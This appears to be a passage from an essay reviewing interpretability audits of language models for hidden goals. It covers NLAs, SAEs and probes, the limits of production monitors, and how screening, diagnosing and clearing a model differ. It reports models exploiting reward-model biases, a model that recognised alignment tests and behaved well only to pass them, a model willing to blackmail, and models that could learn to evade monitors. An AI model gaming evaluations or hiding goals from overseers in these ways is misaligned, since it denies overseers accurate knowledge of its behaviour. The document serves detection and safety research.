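Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026, using an AI agent to audit a Haiku 3.5 model with the same planted goal. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original study. They ran it with different sets of tools, including an SAE, an NLA, a search of the training data and conversations with the target model. The SAE and the NLA were trained only on generic text, without the invented documents.

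They first checked whether the NLA could reveal anything relevant. They used nine prompts. Some asked about a hidden goal, and some, such as a request for an omelette recipe, invited one of the model's odd behaviours. They read the NLA's descriptions at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. As the NLA's training progressed, the descriptions generally mentioned biased scoring models more often, and some even named the invented Oxford study that had catalogued the biases. This happened on generic prompts too, so the information was available even when the model had no opportunity to act on it. Reading activations has its clearest advantage over watching behaviour in such cases.

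In the full audit, agents with the NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply, and found the addition described as an example of "known reward model biases". The NLA also raised the success rate for agents that could search all the training data.

The NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the documents were. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the NLA was mostly a distraction. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they tended to look in data from later stages of training, where they expected this kind of problem to start. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they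 found.

The SAE did not reliably help with any set of tools. It had features for chocolate in recipes and for other individual biases, but none for the idea that scoring models are biased. In an earlier audit by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. An SAE's dictionary contains mostly what is common in its training data, so it is likely to lack a feature for a rare goal. The NLA, by contrast, can put a description together from ordinary words.

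The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for the biases of scoring models. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the scoring models. An auditor who read only the later layer would have found a list of quirks but missed what they had in common. With a natural goal, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

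The audit tested what information the target model had. An agent won if its report established that the target knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. A model that had read the documents but never acted on them could in principle meet this criterion, although in this case the agent had usually also seen the model act on a bias. The descriptions linked the action to the scorers, but the audit did not change the target's representation of the scorers to see whether the model stopped adding chocolate.

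The researchers started the NLA's training from the target model, so the verbaliser had its own memory of the invented study and might have mentioned it regardless of which activation it received. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, since an NLA there would presumably have started with the same memory. Running the successful NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly. Whether the knowledge came from the verbaliser's memory or the activation hardly matters for screening, because the verbaliser could have got this memory only from the model under suspicion, but it does matter for any claim about what the target was representing when it wrote the recipe.

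The grading may have favoured the NLA slightly. The researchers found that the earlier audit's rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. They tuned the new rubric on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, and finalised it before grading all the runs. The clause also applied to evidence from SAEs, so it does not explain the difference between the two tools.

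### "Reward", "bias", "secretly" and "trick"

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, gave similar hints. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results from two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit the biases of scoring models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

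These readings are evidence about what information the model holds in a form it could put into words. When screening a model, "secretly" in the middle of a coding task is a useful warning, and the lens needs neither labelled examples of sabotage nor a trained verbaliser. But a single word doesn't show who is tricking whom. The same word might appear when the model notices a trick in the user's code or writes a story about a thief. "Reward" and "bias" could reflect knowledge of the scoring models or an attempt to please them.

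Another experiment in the same work shows the kind of evidence that would strengthen the case. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, the model behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although the training had not directly rewarded that behaviour. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during these conversations, and ablating those representations removed most of the improvement.

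Here the researchers planted a disposition, read it from the activations, and showed that the behaviour depended on it. This test of causal use suggests that the model acts on these principles rather than merely knowing them. The ablation could also have removed related content, so transferring a different principle and getting the matching behaviour would be stronger evidence. The equivalent experiment on the model that exploits biases would be to remove "reward" and "bias" and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.

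### When a model stops treating the scene as fake

Some hidden goals may not show in an evaluation because the model recognises it is being evaluated. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in some alignment evaluations the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed.

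*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

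Both interventions test causal use, in this case of the model's recognition that a scene is artificial. They suggest that this recognition was suppressing bad behaviour. They don't identify a goal behind the behaviour or establish that there was one, since a model can misbehave out of habit or confusion. It is still very important to know that a model would blackmail someone if the situation seemed real, whether or not the auditor can name its goal.

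The intervention may also have created some of the behaviour. A representation of "fictional" might help a model keep a story separate from its own decisions, and without it, the model could start acting like the characters in the story. Nanda and colleagues say the central difficulty in such work is verifying that a change comes from the model's awareness and not from side effects. Auditors can check this by removing unrelated directions of the same size, and by making the scenario more realistic without changing the activations directly. If the more realistic scenario produces the same behaviour, side effects are a much less likely explanation.

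### Judging methods by what they find

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge methods by success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal. One of their examples is finding the goal that Marks and colleagues planted in a model. With this approach, they would not start by asking which kind of faithfulness an explanation has.

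They came to this view after spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, which they felt taught them little. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they could not say what a smaller, nonzero error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks, including when SAE-based probes failed on new kinds of data. SAEs did help discover things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal. But SAEs were no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated.

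The rare-goal calculation supports part of this argument. An auditor can't tell from a substitution score of 99% whether the missing 1% includes a goal. An audit with a known answer directly tests whether a method finds one. Planted goals are also the only practical way to measure how often a detector misses, because nobody knows how many natural goals it has failed to find.

The view still includes causal tests. Nanda and colleagues count making a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about a model, and then checking it, as a proxy task. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that a single direction controls refusal, so ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. A claim that a model pursues an aim could be tested the same way.

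The main weakness of this evidence is that results on planted goals may not carry over to natural ones. The planted goal in these audits came from documents that named it and described it at length, so the model had ready-made words for it. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might have no name and might be spread over representations that also serve other functions. Nanda and colleagues warn about proxies of this kind. A lie detector that only catches a model explicitly thinking that it should lie now could score perfectly on a benchmark and fail on real strategic deception.

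Others object to the approach as a whole. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that NLAs provide neither understanding nor a reliable measure, because nobody can trace a description to a part of the activation and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. It recommends committing either to understanding the network or to improving the measure.

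Those criticisms of NLAs are fair, but I don't think they force that choice. Invented details are acceptable in screening if each worrying description is then tested independently, as happened with the Russian replies and the faulty training data. Such details are much more serious if someone treats a description as a diagnosis, or treats the absence of a worrying description as proof that a model is safe.

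### Monitors in use

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. The team used to focus on decomposing networks into understandable parts and describing how they interact, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors it runs in production.

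Lindsey considers the work urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on activations. However, the team does not consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

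Compute limits what such monitors can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation they explain, so it is impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, let alone every token a model produces during training. Linear probes and SAEs need far less compute. It therefore makes sense to run a probe on everything and use NLAs only on what it flags, although the NLAs will then miss any goal the probe misses.

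Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons, which take even fewer resources to use because the model already has them. They chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

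Any of these monitors can become unreliable if developers train a model against it, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of losing the goal.

### What each decision requires

When auditors screen a model for hidden goals, missing a goal is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so they can accept an explanation that is faithful only to the information in a layer. They can also accept not knowing whether the model pursues an aim or only represents it. But they need measured rates of misses and false alarms on data unlike the training data.

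Screening can sometimes find a hidden goal before it becomes active. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original and looked for the ones behind the new behaviour. The methods they built on this comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights, including backdoors, which depend on a trigger. A rare trigger is much less of an obstacle here because nobody has to produce it first. But the comparison needs a trusted earlier version of the model, and it can only find what has changed since that version.

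A diagnosis has to identify the model's goal, and a wrong one could lead developers to remove a harmless piece of knowledge while the real cause remains. Auditors therefore need to test whether the goal they identify causes the behavior. In the model with the planted goal, they could take the representation of "scorers prefer chocolate" from a context where the model has read this, insert it into one where the model has read that scorers prefer cinnamon, and check whether the recipes change. They could then block the model's usual way of pleasing the scorers and see whether it finds another. The intervention should not change unrelated answers, and the same search should find nothing in a model without the planted goal.

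Clearing a model of hidden goals is much harder because auditors must rule out goals they did not find. Suppose they examine 10,000 random contexts with a perfect detector and find no sign of a goal. They can be 95% confident that such a goal is active in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 contexts. If the model has 10 million conversations a day, the goal could still be active in up to about 3,000 of them. If the detector catches only half of the active cases, that limit doubles.

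Even that limit holds only if the contexts tested resemble those in which the model will be used. A goal that becomes active only on a certain date, or only with a user from a certain company, may not be active in any context the auditors can test.

To clear a model of hidden goals, auditors would need an explanation that preserves the model's behaviour in the contexts where a goal would matter, and they would have to examine its worst failures in those contexts one by one. They would also need to show that their detectors find goals planted in similar models, including goals that no document describes. Causal tests would then settle whether any remaining suspicious content affects what the model does.

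Good behaviour is not enough to rule out a hidden goal. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although a test of the models' answers would have suggested that it was gone. The study concerned knowledge rather than goals, but training that penalises a goal's visible effects could leave the goal in place in the same way.
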